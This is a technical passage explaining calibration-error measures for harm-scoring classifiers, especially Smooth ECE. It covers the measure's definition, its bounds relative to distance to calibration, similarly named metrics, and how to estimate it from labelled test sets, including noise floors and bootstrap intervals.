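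Every calibrated classifier divides texts into groups and gives each text its group's rate of harm as a score. ECE is the average absolute change in scores needed to do this when texts are grouped by their existing scores. dCE is the smallest such change over all possible groupings, so it never exceeds ECE.

If the ten invented texts are all the texts there are, we can calibrate their scores by dividing them into three groups and giving each text a score equal to the fraction of its group that is harmful. That score is 0 for H, I and J; 1/3 for E, F and G; and 3/4 for A, B, C and D. The total change in scores is 0.19 + 0.38 + 0.55 = 1.12, or 0.112 per text. No grouping can do much better, because the average score is 0.51 but only 40% of the texts are harmful, so calibration requires an average change of at least 0.11. dCE is therefore 0.11, while binned ECE ranged from 0.11 to 0.32.

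Binned ECE can also be lower than dCE, because errors cancel within wide bins. Błasiok and colleagues show that the population value of binned ECE plus the average bin width is always an upper bound on dCE. With ten equal-width bins, the population value can therefore be at most 0.1 below dCE. They recommend adding the width when bins are necessary, and shifting all the boundaries together by a random amount so that the result doesn't depend on whether a boundary falls at 0.5.

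### What scores and labels can reveal

Finding dCE requires knowing which texts could be regrouped, and so knowing more about each text than its score and label. An evaluator usually has only scores and labels. Błasiok and colleagues therefore define a consistent calibration measure as one that stays between two powers of dCE:

$$b \cdot \text{dCE}^{\,s} \;\le\; \text{measure} \;\le\; a \cdot \text{dCE}^{\,c}$$

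The constants a, b, c and s are positive and don't depend on the classifier or the data. The upper bound guarantees that the measure is small for a nearly calibrated classifier, and the lower bound guarantees that it is not small for one that is far from calibrated. ECE fails the upper bound, as the jump to 0.49 shows. The Brier score also fails it, because a classifier that scores every text 0.5 when half are harmful is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25.

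No measure computed from scores and labels alone can be proportional to dCE. The following table adapts the counterexample in Błasiok and colleagues' proof, using four kinds of text and two possible sets of harm rates.

| Kind of text | Share of texts | Score | Rate of harm, case 1 | Rate of harm, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 45% | 0.45 | 50% | 55% |
| Q | 5% | 0.45 | 100% | 55% |
| R | 45% | 0.55 | 50% | 45% |
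| S | 5% | 0.55 | 0% | 45% |

In both cases, 55% of the texts scored 0.45 are harmful and 45% of those scored 0.55 are, so the two cases look identical from the scores and labels alone. In case 1, swapping the scores of Q and S makes the classifier perfectly calibrated. This changes the scores of only 10% of the texts, by 0.1 each, so dCE is at most 0.01. In case 2, the smallest change that gives perfect calibration is to move every score to 0.5, so dCE is 0.05.

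The two distances differ by a larger factor as the errors shrink. With scores of 0.495 and 0.505 and the shares of Q and S reduced to match, the distances are 0.0001 and 0.005. The first shrinks with the square of the error and the second in proportion to the error, so s must be at least twice c in any consistent measure. Błasiok and colleagues also proved that the gap is never worse than quadratic. If d is the smallest dCE compatible with the scores and labels, the true dCE is at most 4√d.

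### Measures that avoid fixed bins

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 calibration metrics and estimates that researchers have recently added about ten a year. Smooth ECE, the subject of the next section, is one of the consistent metrics.

Another is the Laplace kernel calibration error, which Błasiok and colleagues recommend for practical use:

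$$\text{kCE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(y_i - f_i)(y_j - f_j)\,e^{-|f_i - f_j|}}$$

The formula multiplies the residuals (label minus score) of every pair of texts and adds up the products, giving more weight to pairs with similar scores. If the classifier overestimates harm throughout some range, the residuals there are mostly negative, their products are mostly positive, and the sum grows. If positive and negative residuals are mixed, the products cancel. In the two-text example, the error is 0 when both texts score 0.5 and about 0.05 when they score 0.49 and 0.51. If a Gaussian kernel replaces the exponential one, the measure is no longer consistent, even though the Gaussian also gives more weight to similar scores. The main drawback of the kernel error is that it is harder to explain to an operator, because a value of 0.05 is not an average gap or an average change in scores.

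Logit-smoothed ECE, introduced by Chidambaram and colleagues, stays closer to the original ECE. It adds random noise to each text's logit, converts the result back to a score, and computes ECE on the noisy scores. Because the noise mixes texts that had nearly equal scores, small changes in the scores no longer make the result jump. The noise width replaces the bin width, but affects the result much less than the bin width did. In the simulation where binned ECE alternated between 0 and 0.5, the smoothed version stayed near 0 except when the noise was very wide.

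Chidambaram and colleagues then compared binned ECE with logit-smoothed ECE on real image classifiers, where binned ECE did better than the theory suggests. For three models on each of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 benchmarks, binned ECE hardly changed between 1 and 100 bins, and logit-smoothed ECE stayed close to it. On ImageNet, binned ECE, logit-smoothed ECE and Smooth ECE were nearly identical for every model. The researchers conclude that the theoretical flaws of ECE may not matter much in practice, though they say their evaluation is not comprehensive.

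These results, shown in plots, are for the confidence of the top label on large test sets. If even a single bin gives nearly the same answer as 100, the errors probably all go in the same direction, as they do for a model that is overconfident at every level. Errors then don't cancel within bins, so the choice of bins makes little difference. The result could be different for a guard model that overestimates harm at some scores and underestimates it at others, or for any model tested on a few hundred texts.

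### Usefulness for decisions

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, argue that a good metric should be testable, meaning that one can estimate it reliably from a finite sample, and actionable, meaning that a low value guarantees good decisions. ECE is not testable, but it is actionable. If an operator blocks every text that scores above a threshold, and the losses from a false alarm and a miss add up to 1, no other way of using the scores could lower the expected loss by more than the ECE.

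dCE offers no such guarantee. In an example from the paper, 75% of cases are positive, and a model scores each positive case slightly below 0.75 and each negative case slightly above it. Moving all the scores to 0.75 would calibrate the model, so dCE is tiny. But anyone who uses a threshold of 0.75 gets every case wrong. The researchers also simulated 100 models with varying degrees of miscalibration. Those with a low ECE reliably had little avoidable loss, while dCE had at best a weak relationship with it. The example does depend on the threshold falling exactly where the scores cluster, but an operator who derives a threshold from costs can't rule this out.

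Rossellini and colleagues' alternative, Cutoff Calibration Error, is related to cumulative-difference plots, which need no bins. These plots show the running total of the residuals, divided by n, with the texts sorted by score. The curve stays nearly flat for a calibrated classifier, falls where the classifier overestimates harm, and rises where it underestimates harm. Cutoff Calibration Error is the largest net rise or fall between any two points on the curve. For the ten invented texts, the largest net change is the fall across the five texts from F to B in order of score. Their scores add up to 3.58, but only two are harmful, so the error is 1.58/10, or about 0.16.

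Cutoff Calibration Error is testable, and an operator who changes the scores without reordering the texts can gain at most twice its value. However, it isn't robust to small changes, and in the two-text example it jumps from 0 to 0.245.

Chatterjee and Barber make the same two demands of rankECE, which approximates squared ECE. Suppose two texts have the same score. The expected product of their residuals is then the squared gap at that score. Few texts have exactly the same score, so rankECE sorts the texts and uses neighbours instead:

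$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i - f_i)(y_{i+1} - f_{i+1})$$

For a calibrated classifier, the expected total of the products is zero, so rankECE doesn't have the upward bias of binned ECE. The ten invented texts have a rankECE of −0.03, which provides no evidence of miscalibration, despite a binned ECE of up to 0.32.

In Chatterjee and Barber's experiments with sentiment classifiers, rankECE was closer to the reference value of squared ECE than binned estimates were. They also derive a test for perfect calibration. With 1,000 texts and evenly spread scores, it rejects calibration at the 5% level if rankECE exceeds about 0.0095, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.1 between score and true probability. Detecting smaller errors takes more data. rankECE can also miss errors that change direction over score ranges narrower than the gap between neighbouring texts' scores.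 It converges to squared ECE as the sample grows, so it has the same discontinuity, and a classifier with a dCE of 0.01 can still score very badly on it.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, list robustness to small changes as a third requirement and extension beyond two labels as a fourth, and write that no known measure meets all four. The fourth matters less for harm scores. Gopalan and Hu write that the smooth calibration error, a consistent measure that differs from Smooth ECE, meets the other three, including usefulness for decisions. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) qualifies the claim about decisions, because the guarantee applies only to the square root of the smooth calibration error. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 therefore limits the avoidable loss to 0.1, and only if the operator uses a more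 flexible rule than a fixed threshold. The paper proposes a measure, SCDL, that is testable and actionable without the square root and changes only slightly when the scores change slightly.

### Computing the distance exactly

An evaluator who knew everything about the texts could in principle calculate dCE itself. Qiao (2026) proved in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that this is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in all cases. Case 1 in the table of four kinds of text suggests why. The small repair worked because Q and S made up exactly the right share of the texts. If many texts of different frequencies took the place of Q and S, the evaluator would have to find a subset whose frequencies added up to exactly the right total. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, and Qiao's proof builds on it.

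The calculation is easy in the special case where all texts are equally common and each is definitely harmful or definitely harmless. For this case, Qiao gives an algorithm whose running time grows with the fourth power of the number of texts. The ten invented texts fit this case, as does any test set of distinct texts with 0/1 labels. Qiao also gives an approximation method for other cases, but its running time increases so steeply with the required accuracy that it is mainly of theoretical interest.

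The dCE of a test set may differ from the dCE of the traffic it came from. It takes on the order of 1/ε³ texts to make it unlikely that the test set overstates the true distance by more than ε. Ruling out an understatement is much harder, because the required sample size grows at least with the square root of the number of possible texts, which is practically unlimited for a guard model. Rossellini and colleagues describe dCE as testable, but Qiao's result means that the exact distance can't be tested with a sample of realistic size.

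Qiao's proof uses a classifier that scores half of all texts 0.5, a quarter 1/3 and a quarter 2/3, with a 50% rate of harm at every score. If each text has a 50% chance of being harmful, every score has to move to 0.5, and dCE is 1/12. If the texts scored 0.5 are instead a mix of definitely harmful and definitely harmless ones, moving some harmless ones to 1/3 and some harmful ones to 2/3 corrects the rates at those scores, and dCE is only about 1/24. An evaluator with one label per text can't distinguish these cases, but one with several independent votes per text could, because annotators would split on the uncertain texts and agree on the rest. Without such votes, an evaluator has to use a consistent measure in place of dCE.

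## How Smooth ECE is defined

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) replaces the bins of binned ECE with a bell-shaped curve, which is used to blend each text with others of similar score. The resulting measure, Smooth ECE (smECE), is a consistent calibration measure. Others already existed, but researchers kept using binned ECE. Błasiok and Nakkiran think one reason is that people can read binned ECE off a reliability diagram, and they designed smECE to have a matching diagram.

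### Spreading out the residuals

The calculation starts with each text's residual, y − f. A text scored 0.7 has a residual of +0.3 if it is harmful and −0.7 if it is harmless. In a perfectly calibrated classifier, the residuals at each score average to zero.

A kernel then spreads each residual over nearby scores. The kernel K_σ(t, f) is a bell curve centred on the text's score f, with an area of 1 and a width of σ, the bandwidth. If σ is 0.05, about 68% of the residual of a text scored 0.7 lands between 0.65 and 0.75. Averaging these spread-out residuals over all texts gives a single curve, which is positive where the classifier underestimates harm and negative where it overestimates harm. The error at bandwidth σ is the total area between this curve and zero, with areas below zero counted as positive:

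$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Big|\,E\big[K_\sigma(t, f)\,(y - f)\big]\Big|\,dt$$

Residuals of opposite sign cancel where their bell curves overlap. As σ shrinks towards zero, only residuals of texts with almost identical scores can cancel, and the result approaches population ECE. When σ is very large, all the residuals combine, leaving only the difference between the average score and the prevalence. The result always lies between these two values.

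Equivalently, suppose we add random noise of width σ to every score and group the texts by their noisy scores. Then smECE_σ is the absolute value of each group's mean residual, averaged over the groups.

The definition also applies to confidence if f is the confidence and y = 1 means that the verdict is correct. In the earlier example of a classifier whose harm probabilities are all 0.2 too high but whose confidence is perfectly calibrated, smECE is 0.2 for the harm probability and 0 for the confidence.

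### Reflecting the kernel at 0 and 1

Scores can't go below 0 or above 1, but an ordinary bell curve has no such limits. For a text scored 0.98 and a bandwidth of 0.06, 37% of the curve lies above 1. Błasiok and Nakkiran fold this part back inside, as if there were a mirror at 1 and another at 0, so whatever would have landed at 1.03 lands at 0.97. If φ_σ is the density of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the reflected kernel is

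$$K_\sigma(t, f) = \sum_{k} \big[\varphi_\sigma(t - f - 2k) + \varphi_\sigma(t + f - 2k)\big]$$

where k runs over all whole numbers. At small bandwidths, only three terms make a noticeable difference: the curve centred on f and its mirror images centred on −f and 2 − f.

In the 2023 version of the paper, Błasiok and Nakkiran explain why they use a reflected kernel with the example of evenly spread scores. Smoothing these scores with an ordinary bell curve and cutting off whatever falls outside 0 to 1 makes scores near 0 and 1 look about half as common as those in the middle. The reflected kernel keeps them evenly spread. This matters for guard models, whose scores often cluster near 0 and 1. An ordinary bell curve would also give a consistent measure if the integral covered the whole number line, but its reliability diagrams would be less informative near 0 and 1.

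### Letting the error set the bandwidth

So far σ is a free choice, like the number of bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran remove this choice by using the fact that smECE_σ never rises as σ grows. Smoothing with a bandwidth of 0.03 and then with 0.04 is the same as smoothing once with 0.05, because the squares of the bandwidths add. Widening the bandwidth is therefore another round of averaging, which can cancel positive and negative parts of the curve but can't create new area.

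As σ increases from zero, the error stays level or falls while σ itself rises, so the two are equal at exactly one point. Smooth ECE is the value at that point:

$$\text{smECE} = \sigma^* \quad\text{where}\quad \text{smECE}_{\sigma^*} = \sigma^*$$

For a perfectly calibrated classifier, smECE_σ is zero at every bandwidth, and smECE is 0.

This rule smooths a badly calibrated classifier heavily and a nearly calibrated one lightly. A bandwidth that is too small brings back the jumps of ECE, while one that is too large lets real errors at different scores cancel. Błasiok and Nakkiran smooth because the true calibration function can itself change abruptly when the scores change slightly, so even an evaluator with unlimited data would need a bandwidth above zero. Statisticians, by contrast, often choose a bandwidth to get the best estimate of a curve from limited data, and they smooth less as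 they get more data.

For the ten invented texts, the error is about 0.136 at a bandwidth of 0.12 and about 0.131 at a bandwidth of 0.13, so smECE is 0.13, slightly above their dCE of 0.11.

### Two worked cases

Suppose a classifier scores every text 0.7, and 40% of the texts are harmful. The average residual is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. All the bell curves have the same centre, so the smoothed curve is −0.3 times a single kernel. The kernel has an area of 1, so the error is 0.3 at every bandwidth, and smECE is 0.3. ECE and dCE are also 0.3. More generally, if a classifier's errors all go in the same direction, smoothing cancels none of them, and smECE equals ECE.

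The second case is the earlier pair of equally common texts, a harmless one scored 0.49 and a harmful one scored 0.51. The residuals are −0.49 and +0.49. The smoothed curve is the difference between two bell curves whose centres are 0.02 apart, and its total area is

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = 0.49\,\big(2\Phi(0.01/\sigma) - 1\big)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula ignores reflection, which has almost no effect this far from 0 and 1. The table shows the error in both cases at several bandwidths.

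| Bandwidth σ | All texts scored 0.7, 40% harmful | Texts scored 0.49 and 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.300 | 0.490 |
| 0.01 | 0.300 | 0.335 |
| 0.05 | 0.300 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.039 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.013 |

In the last column, the error equals the bandwidth at about 0.062, which is therefore the smECE. It is much closer to the dCE of 0.01 than to the ECE of 0.49, but still about six times the dCE.

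If the scores are 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ for some small δ, smECE is roughly 0.63√δ. Unlike ECE, it goes smoothly to zero as δ shrinks, but moving the scores 100 times closer to 0.5 divides it by only ten.

### Why the method smooths residuals and not outcomes

Smoothing the outcomes y, though a more obvious method, can report an error even when a classifier is perfectly calibrated. This method estimates the rate of harm at every score t and measures how far the estimate is from t. Błasiok and Nakkiran give the example of a classifier that always outputs 0.5 for the toss of a fair coin, which is perfectly calibrated. The smoothed rate is 0.5 everywhere, but the kernel also spreads the predictions over a range of scores around 0.5. At t = 0.6, the method compares a rate of 0.5 with a score of 0.6 and records an error of 0.1 that the smoothing created. Averaged over the bell curve, the error is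 about 0.8σ, or 0.08 when the bandwidth σ is 0.1.

If a classifier scores every input 0.5 and half the outcomes are positive, smoothing the residuals gives an error of zero, because half of them are +0.5 and half are −0.5. Any perfectly calibrated classifier also has zero error, since its residuals average to zero at each score before the kernel blends them. Smoothing the outcomes instead can make the error rise as σ increases, and the argument for a single fixed point requires that it never does.

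The reliability diagram shows smoothed outcomes rather than smoothed residuals, because adding t to the smoothed residual would sometimes give impossible rates. For example, if every text is harmful and scores 0.7, the smoothed residual is 0.3 everywhere, and the plot would show a rate of 1.2 at t = 0.9. Błasiok and Nakkiran plot the smoothed rate of harm together with the density of the scores, both at bandwidth σ*. The average gap in the diagram differs from smECE by at most 0.8σ*, so it lies between 0.2 and 1.8 times smECE. The diagram shows where the errors are, but estimating the average gap by eye gives only a rough idea of smECE.

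### How closely Smooth ECE tracks distance to calibration

Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{dCE} \;\le\; \text{smECE} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\text{dCE}}$$

Here dCE means the smallest distance compatible with the scores and labels, because Smooth ECE uses no other information about the texts.

The lower bound comes from a lemma that dCE ≤ smECE_σ + σ at any bandwidth. One way to see this is to calibrate the classifier in two steps. First add noise of width σ to every score. Then replace each noisy score with the actual rate of harm among the texts that share it, which makes the new scores perfectly calibrated. The distance between a text's original score and its new one is at most the sum of two gaps:

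- The gap between the group's rate of harm and its average original score. Over all groups, this averages smECE_σ.
- The gap between the text's own original score and the group's average original score. This averages at most σ, because the texts came together only through noise of width σ.

At the fixed point, smECE_σ and σ both equal smECE, so dCE is at most twice smECE.

The upper bound comes from a second lemma, smECE_σ ≤ (1 + 1/σ) dCE. Start with the nearest perfectly calibrated scores, for which smECE_σ is zero, and move each score back to its original value. Moving one score by δ changes the text's residual by δ. It also shifts the text's bell curve sideways by δ, which changes the area by at most δ/σ. Over all texts, the average change is at most (1 + 1/σ) dCE. At the fixed point, this becomes smECE ≤ (1 + 1/smECE) dCE. Multiplying both sides by smECE gives

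$$\text{smECE}^2 \;\le\; (\text{smECE} + 1)\,\text{dCE} \;\le\; 2\,\text{dCE}$$

because smECE is never more than 1. This gives smECE ≤ √(2 dCE), which is slightly tighter than the bound in the paper.

The first lemma implies that if a classifier has an smECE of 0.03, some randomised adjustment of its scores would make it perfectly calibrated while changing them by at most 0.06 on average. The lemma only supports a limit of twice the smECE, although the paper's summary gives the limit as the smECE itself.

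The square root in the upper bound makes smECE hard to convert into a distance. Under the two bounds, an smECE of 0.06 is compatible with any dCE from 0.0009 to 0.12. Smooth ECE can also rank two classifiers in the opposite order from dCE. A classifier that scores every text 0.55 when half of the texts are harmful has an smECE and a dCE of 0.05. The classifier with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 has a higher smECE, at 0.062, but a dCE of at most 0.01. Evaluators shouldn't rely much on small differences in smECE between guard models without also looking at their reliability diagrams.

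Part of this uncertainty is unavoidable for any measure based on scores and labels alone. In the earlier table of four kinds of text, Smooth ECE is about 0.06 in both cases, although their dCEs differ.

Some researchers keep the kernel but fix the bandwidth. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which studies calibration in language models, uses σ = 0.05 so that the results are easier to compare with binned ECE at a bin width of 0.05. At this bandwidth, the two lemmas give

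$$\text{dCE} - 0.05 \;\le\; \text{smECE}_{0.05} \;\le\; 21\,\text{dCE}$$

With the bandwidth fixed at 0.05, a result of zero shows only that dCE is at most 0.05. Because the error never rises with σ, the fixed-bandwidth value is at least as high as the standard smECE when the standard smECE is above 0.05, and at most as high when it is below 0.05. For the classifier with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, the fixed-bandwidth value is 0.078, compared with a standard smECE of 0.062. Papers that report smECE should therefore state which bandwidth they used.

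### Smoothing on the logit scale

The standard version treats the difference between 0.01 and 0.03 like the difference between 0.49 and 0.51. For an operator screening traffic in which harm is rare, the first difference is more important, since it means three times the risk. Błasiok and Nakkiran describe a variant for such uses, which spreads the residuals along the logit of the score instead of the score itself:

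$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Big|\,E\big[\varphi_\sigma\big(t - \text{logit}(f)\big)\,(y - f)\big]\Big|\,dt, \qquad \text{logit}(f) = \ln\frac{f}{1 - f}$$

For a guard model that uses two label tokens, logit(f) is the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit. Scores of 0.01 and 0.03 are 1.12 apart on this scale, while 0.49 and 0.51 are only 0.08 apart. Reflection is unnecessary because logits are unbounded. The bandwidth is again chosen to equal the error it produces.

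Suppose half of all texts score 0.01 and 3% of these are harmful, while the other half score 0.03 and 1% of these are harmful. The classifier swaps the two groups' risk levels, and its ECE is 0.02. The standard smECE is about 0.012, because the two groups' bell curves overlap and their errors partly cancel. The logit-scale variant gives the full 0.02, because the groups are too far apart on that scale for their errors to cancel.

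The variant still measures each residual as a difference in probability. If a classifier scores every text 0.001 when 1% are harmful, it underestimates the risk tenfold, but both versions give an error of 0.009. An operator who cares about relative errors in small probabilities needs to compare the predicted and actual rates directly.

Logits also suit the way classifiers are trained. Developers usually train them to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the natural distance between two scores under this loss is the difference between their logits. If the calibration error on this scale is small, no gradual adjustment of the logits can reduce the cross-entropy by much. The logit variant is also consistent with respect to the ordinary dCE, but the guarantee is looser. Combining the paper's bounds gives an upper limit proportional to the fourth root of dCE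 instead of the square root.

The logit variant resembles the logit-smoothed ECE of Chidambaram and colleagues, but their metric compares smoothed outcomes with noisy scores, so it gives the fair-coin classifier a small error.

### Metrics with similar names

Several other calibration metrics have names or abbreviations that are easy to confuse with Smooth ECE.

Wang and Golebiowski (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Calibration using Meta-Regularization*, had already used the name "smooth expected calibration error" (SECE) for a different metric. They needed a calibration error that changes smoothly enough to serve as a training loss for image classifiers. SECE estimates the accuracy at each prediction's confidence as a weighted average over predictions with similar confidence, then averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence. It smooths outcomes, and the user has to choose its bandwidth.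 Lane gives a bandwidth of 0.01, selected by trying a range of values.

The smooth calibration error is the largest value of E[w(f)(y − f)] over all weighting functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1 (Lipschitz functions). It uses no kernel. The slope limit gives similar scores similar weights, so residuals of opposite sign at nearby scores nearly cancel. The measure stays within a factor of two of dCE in either direction, with no square root in the bounds, but it has no matching reliability diagram. Błasiok and Nakkiran use its original name, the weak calibration error, to avoid confusion with their own metric, while Lane and others still call it the smooth calibration error.

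Lane uses the abbreviation SMECE for Smooth ECE, while Leznik uses it for Soft Mean ECE. Soft Mean ECE is the same as binned ECE when the labels are 0 or 1.

Some papers leave it unclear whether they report Smooth ECE or the smooth calibration error. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) labels a column of image classifier results "smECE" but calls the metric "Smooth Calibration Error". The label suggests Smooth ECE, but the paper cites *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, which defines the smooth calibration error using Lipschitz functions. The paper also uses SCE for static calibration error, while Lane uses it for the smooth calibration error. For one of the paper's standard classifiers, the "smECE" is 15.98% and the binned ECE is 16.11%. These figures don't show which metric was used, because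 both candidates equal ECE when a model is overconfident at every confidence level.

The metrics can differ widely when errors go in both directions. The table applies them to the harm probabilities in the two worked cases.

| Metric | All texts scored 0.7, 40% harmful | Texts scored 0.49 and 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth ECE | 0.30 | 0.062 |
| SECE, bandwidth 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.30 | 0.005 |
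| Soft Mean ECE, 10 bins | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Soft Mean ECE, 15 bins | 0.30 | 0 |

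## Estimating Smooth ECE from labelled examples

The definition of Smooth ECE uses averages over all the texts a classifier might receive. An evaluator has only a test set, so they average over that instead. The calculation is simple, but the result is harder to interpret because chance variation in the labels gives even a perfectly calibrated classifier an estimated Smooth ECE above zero.

### The algorithm

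Błasiok and Nakkiran give a procedure with six steps:

1. Collect a score f and a 0/1 label y for each of n texts that nobody used to train or adjust the classifier.
2. Lay a fine grid over the range from 0 to 1. Round each text's score to the nearest grid point and add (y − f)/n to that point's total, using the unrounded score in the residual.
3. Extend the grid past 0 and past 1 with mirror images of the totals.
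4. Pick a bandwidth σ and convolve the totals with a bell curve of that width. This replaces each total with a weighted sum of the totals around it.
5. Add up the absolute values at the grid points between 0 and 1. The sum is smECE_σ.
6. If the sum is greater than σ, try a larger bandwidth, and otherwise try a smaller one. Halve the remaining range each time until it is narrow enough.

For the ten invented texts, the search first tries 0.5 and 0.25, which are both too large, and then 0.125, which is too small. After eight steps it has narrowed smECE to between 0.129 and 0.133.

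The paper's pseudocode leaves out the division by n in step 2. Without it, the result grows with the size of the test set, so any new implementation should include it.

The grid needs about 1/(εσ) points for a numerical error of ε at bandwidth σ, which is 2,000 points for an error of 0.01 at a bandwidth of 0.05. A direct convolution would take millions of multiplications at every step of the search. The fast Fourier transform needs far fewer, and how many it needs depends on the size of the grid, not the number of texts.

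### The relplot package

Błasiok and Nakkiran implemented smooth ECE in Apple's Python package *relplot*. `smECE(f, y)` returns the error, and `rel_diagram(f, y)` draws the smoothed reliability diagram. The package can also convert multiclass logits into confidences, but doing this with a guard model's label logits measures the calibration of its confidence in its predicted label. To measure the calibration of the harm probability, f should be that probability and y should be 1 for harmful texts and 0 otherwise.

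The diagram has four parts:

- The height of the red curve is the estimated rate of harm at each score.
- The thickness of the curve shows how common the scores are. A large gap where the curve is thin adds little to smECE.
- Tick marks show up to 100 individual texts, with harmful ones above the horizontal axis and harmless ones below it.
- A grey band shows 95% bootstrap confidence limits for the curve.

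The toy example on PyPI's *relplot* page is a useful test of an installation. It draws 5,000 evenly spread scores and gives each score f a true rate of f + 0.2 sin(2πf), so the classifier underestimates below 0.5 and overestimates above it. The population ECE is 0.127. Smoothing cancels some of the error around 0.5, where the error changes sign, and lowers the population smECE to about 0.113. The example should print a value close to 0.113.

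### How many texts an estimate needs

Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that about 1/(σ₀ε²) texts are enough to estimate smECE_σ to within ε at every bandwidth above σ₀, with a probability of at least two-thirds. The same holds for smECE itself if its true value is above σ₀. The formula omits a constant factor. If that factor is 1 and σ₀ is 0.05, the error bound is 0.32 for 200 texts, 0.14 for 1,000 and 0.045 for 10,000.

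This worst-case bound guarantees almost nothing with 200 texts, and with 1,000 it can only separate very bad calibration from good. Typical errors are much smaller. For example, if a classifier overestimates harm at every score, its estimated smECE will be close to the average residual, which has a standard error of at most about 0.5/√n. This is 0.035 for 200 texts, 0.016 for 1,000 and 0.005 for 10,000.

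### The noise floor

Like binned ECE, smECE estimates for well-calibrated classifiers are too high on average, because smoothing cancels chance deviations only between texts with similar scores. The noise floor is the average smECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would get on a test set of a given size.

A rough calculation, which is not in Błasiok and Nakkiran's paper, gives its size. Suppose the classifier is perfectly calibrated and its scores are evenly spread. The residual of a text scored t then has a mean of zero and a variance of t(1 − t). Smoothing averages the residuals of nearby texts, which leaves the curve at t with a standard deviation of

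$$\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{2\sqrt{\pi}\,n\sigma}}$$

The average absolute value of a normal variable is 0.80 times its standard deviation, and √(t(1 − t)) averages π/8 between 0 and 1. Together these give

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma \approx \frac{0.166}{\sqrt{n\sigma}}$$

Setting this equal to σ and solving gives

$$\text{noise floor} \approx 0.30\,n^{-1/3}$$

As with binned ECE, the bias is smaller when scores cluster near 0 and 1. For a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.1, which puts 64% of the scores within 0.01 of 0 or 1, the constant drops from 0.30 to about 0.20. The table compares these floors with those for a fixed bandwidth of 0.05 and for binned ECE.

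| Texts | smECE, evenly spread scores | smECE, clustered scores | smECE at σ = 0.05, evenly spread | Binned ECE, 15 bins, evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.012 |

The floor of standard smECE shrinks with the cube root of the number of texts, so halving it takes eight times as many. With a fixed bandwidth or a fixed number of bins, it takes only four times as many, but the resolution does not improve as texts are added. *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification* (2024) finds the same cube-root rate for binned ECE when the number of bins grows with the sample size at the rate that minimises the estimation error.

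An evaluator can check the noise floor for a real classifier without any of these assumptions. The evaluator keeps the scores but replaces the real labels with random ones, labelling each text harmful with a probability equal to its score. The classifier is perfectly calibrated for these labels by construction. The evaluator then computes smECE, and repeats the process with newly drawn labels perhaps 1,000 times. The average smECE is the noise floor, and a perfectly calibrated classifier would exceed the 95th percentile only 5% of the time.

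In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) used this kind of simulation to study binned ECE. They fitted a distribution to an image classifier's confidence scores and simulated a perfectly calibrated model with the same distribution. In a million simulated samples of 200 images each, binned ECE with 15 bins was consistently well above zero. They found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models.

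Subtracting the floor from every estimate would make some of them too low. For example, if the true smECE is 0.10 and the errors all go in the same direction, noise in 1,000 labels moves the curve up and down but rarely across zero. The upward and downward deviations then cancel, so the estimate has almost no bias.

Comparisons between classifiers can mislead when their smECEs are near the floor. On the same 1,000 texts, a perfectly calibrated guard model with evenly spread scores would get an smECE of about 0.03, while an equally well-calibrated model with scores clustered near 0 and 1 would get 0.02. The second model would look better calibrated only because its scores are more extreme.

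Some published results are close to the floor. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) introduces CalibFormer, a small model trained to correct the confidence of language models that classify text from a few examples in the prompt. It reports that, on toxic comments from Wikipedia, CalibFormer cut the smooth ECE of Qwen-3.5-9B's confidence from 10.4% to 3.4%, averaged over ten runs of 300 queries each. With 300 queries and confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the floor is about 3.6%. The improvement is much too large to be noise, but the remaining 3.4% could be entirely noise. Averaging over ten runs makes the figure more stable but doesn't remove the bias. Pooling the predictions from all ten runs before computing smooth ECE would lower the floor to about 1.7%, provided the runs used different queries.

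### Bootstrap intervals

An evaluator can bootstrap smECE by drawing n texts at random with replacement from the test set, computing smECE on them, and repeating this many times. The usual interval is the middle 95% of the results. The *relplot* package prints an interval next to the estimate, for example 0.138 ± 0.016 in one of Błasiok and Nakkiran's demonstrations. To compare two guard models, an evaluator should compute both models' smECE on each resample and bootstrap the difference, because the models share texts and label errors.

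The interval shows how much the estimate would vary from one test set to another. Resampling adds to the upward bias rather than correcting it, because the original labels contain one round of chance variation and drawing from them adds a second of about the same size. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, this doubles the variance of the smoothed curve and raises the average smECE by a factor of about 1.26 (the cube root of 2). With 200 texts and evenly spread scores, the estimate would average 0.05 and the resamples about 0.065. The interval will practically never include zero, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of miscalibration. The right test for miscalibration is to redraw the labels from the scores. Apple suggests that users may want to turn off bootstrapping for small datasets.

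### Estimates that are too low, and upper bounds

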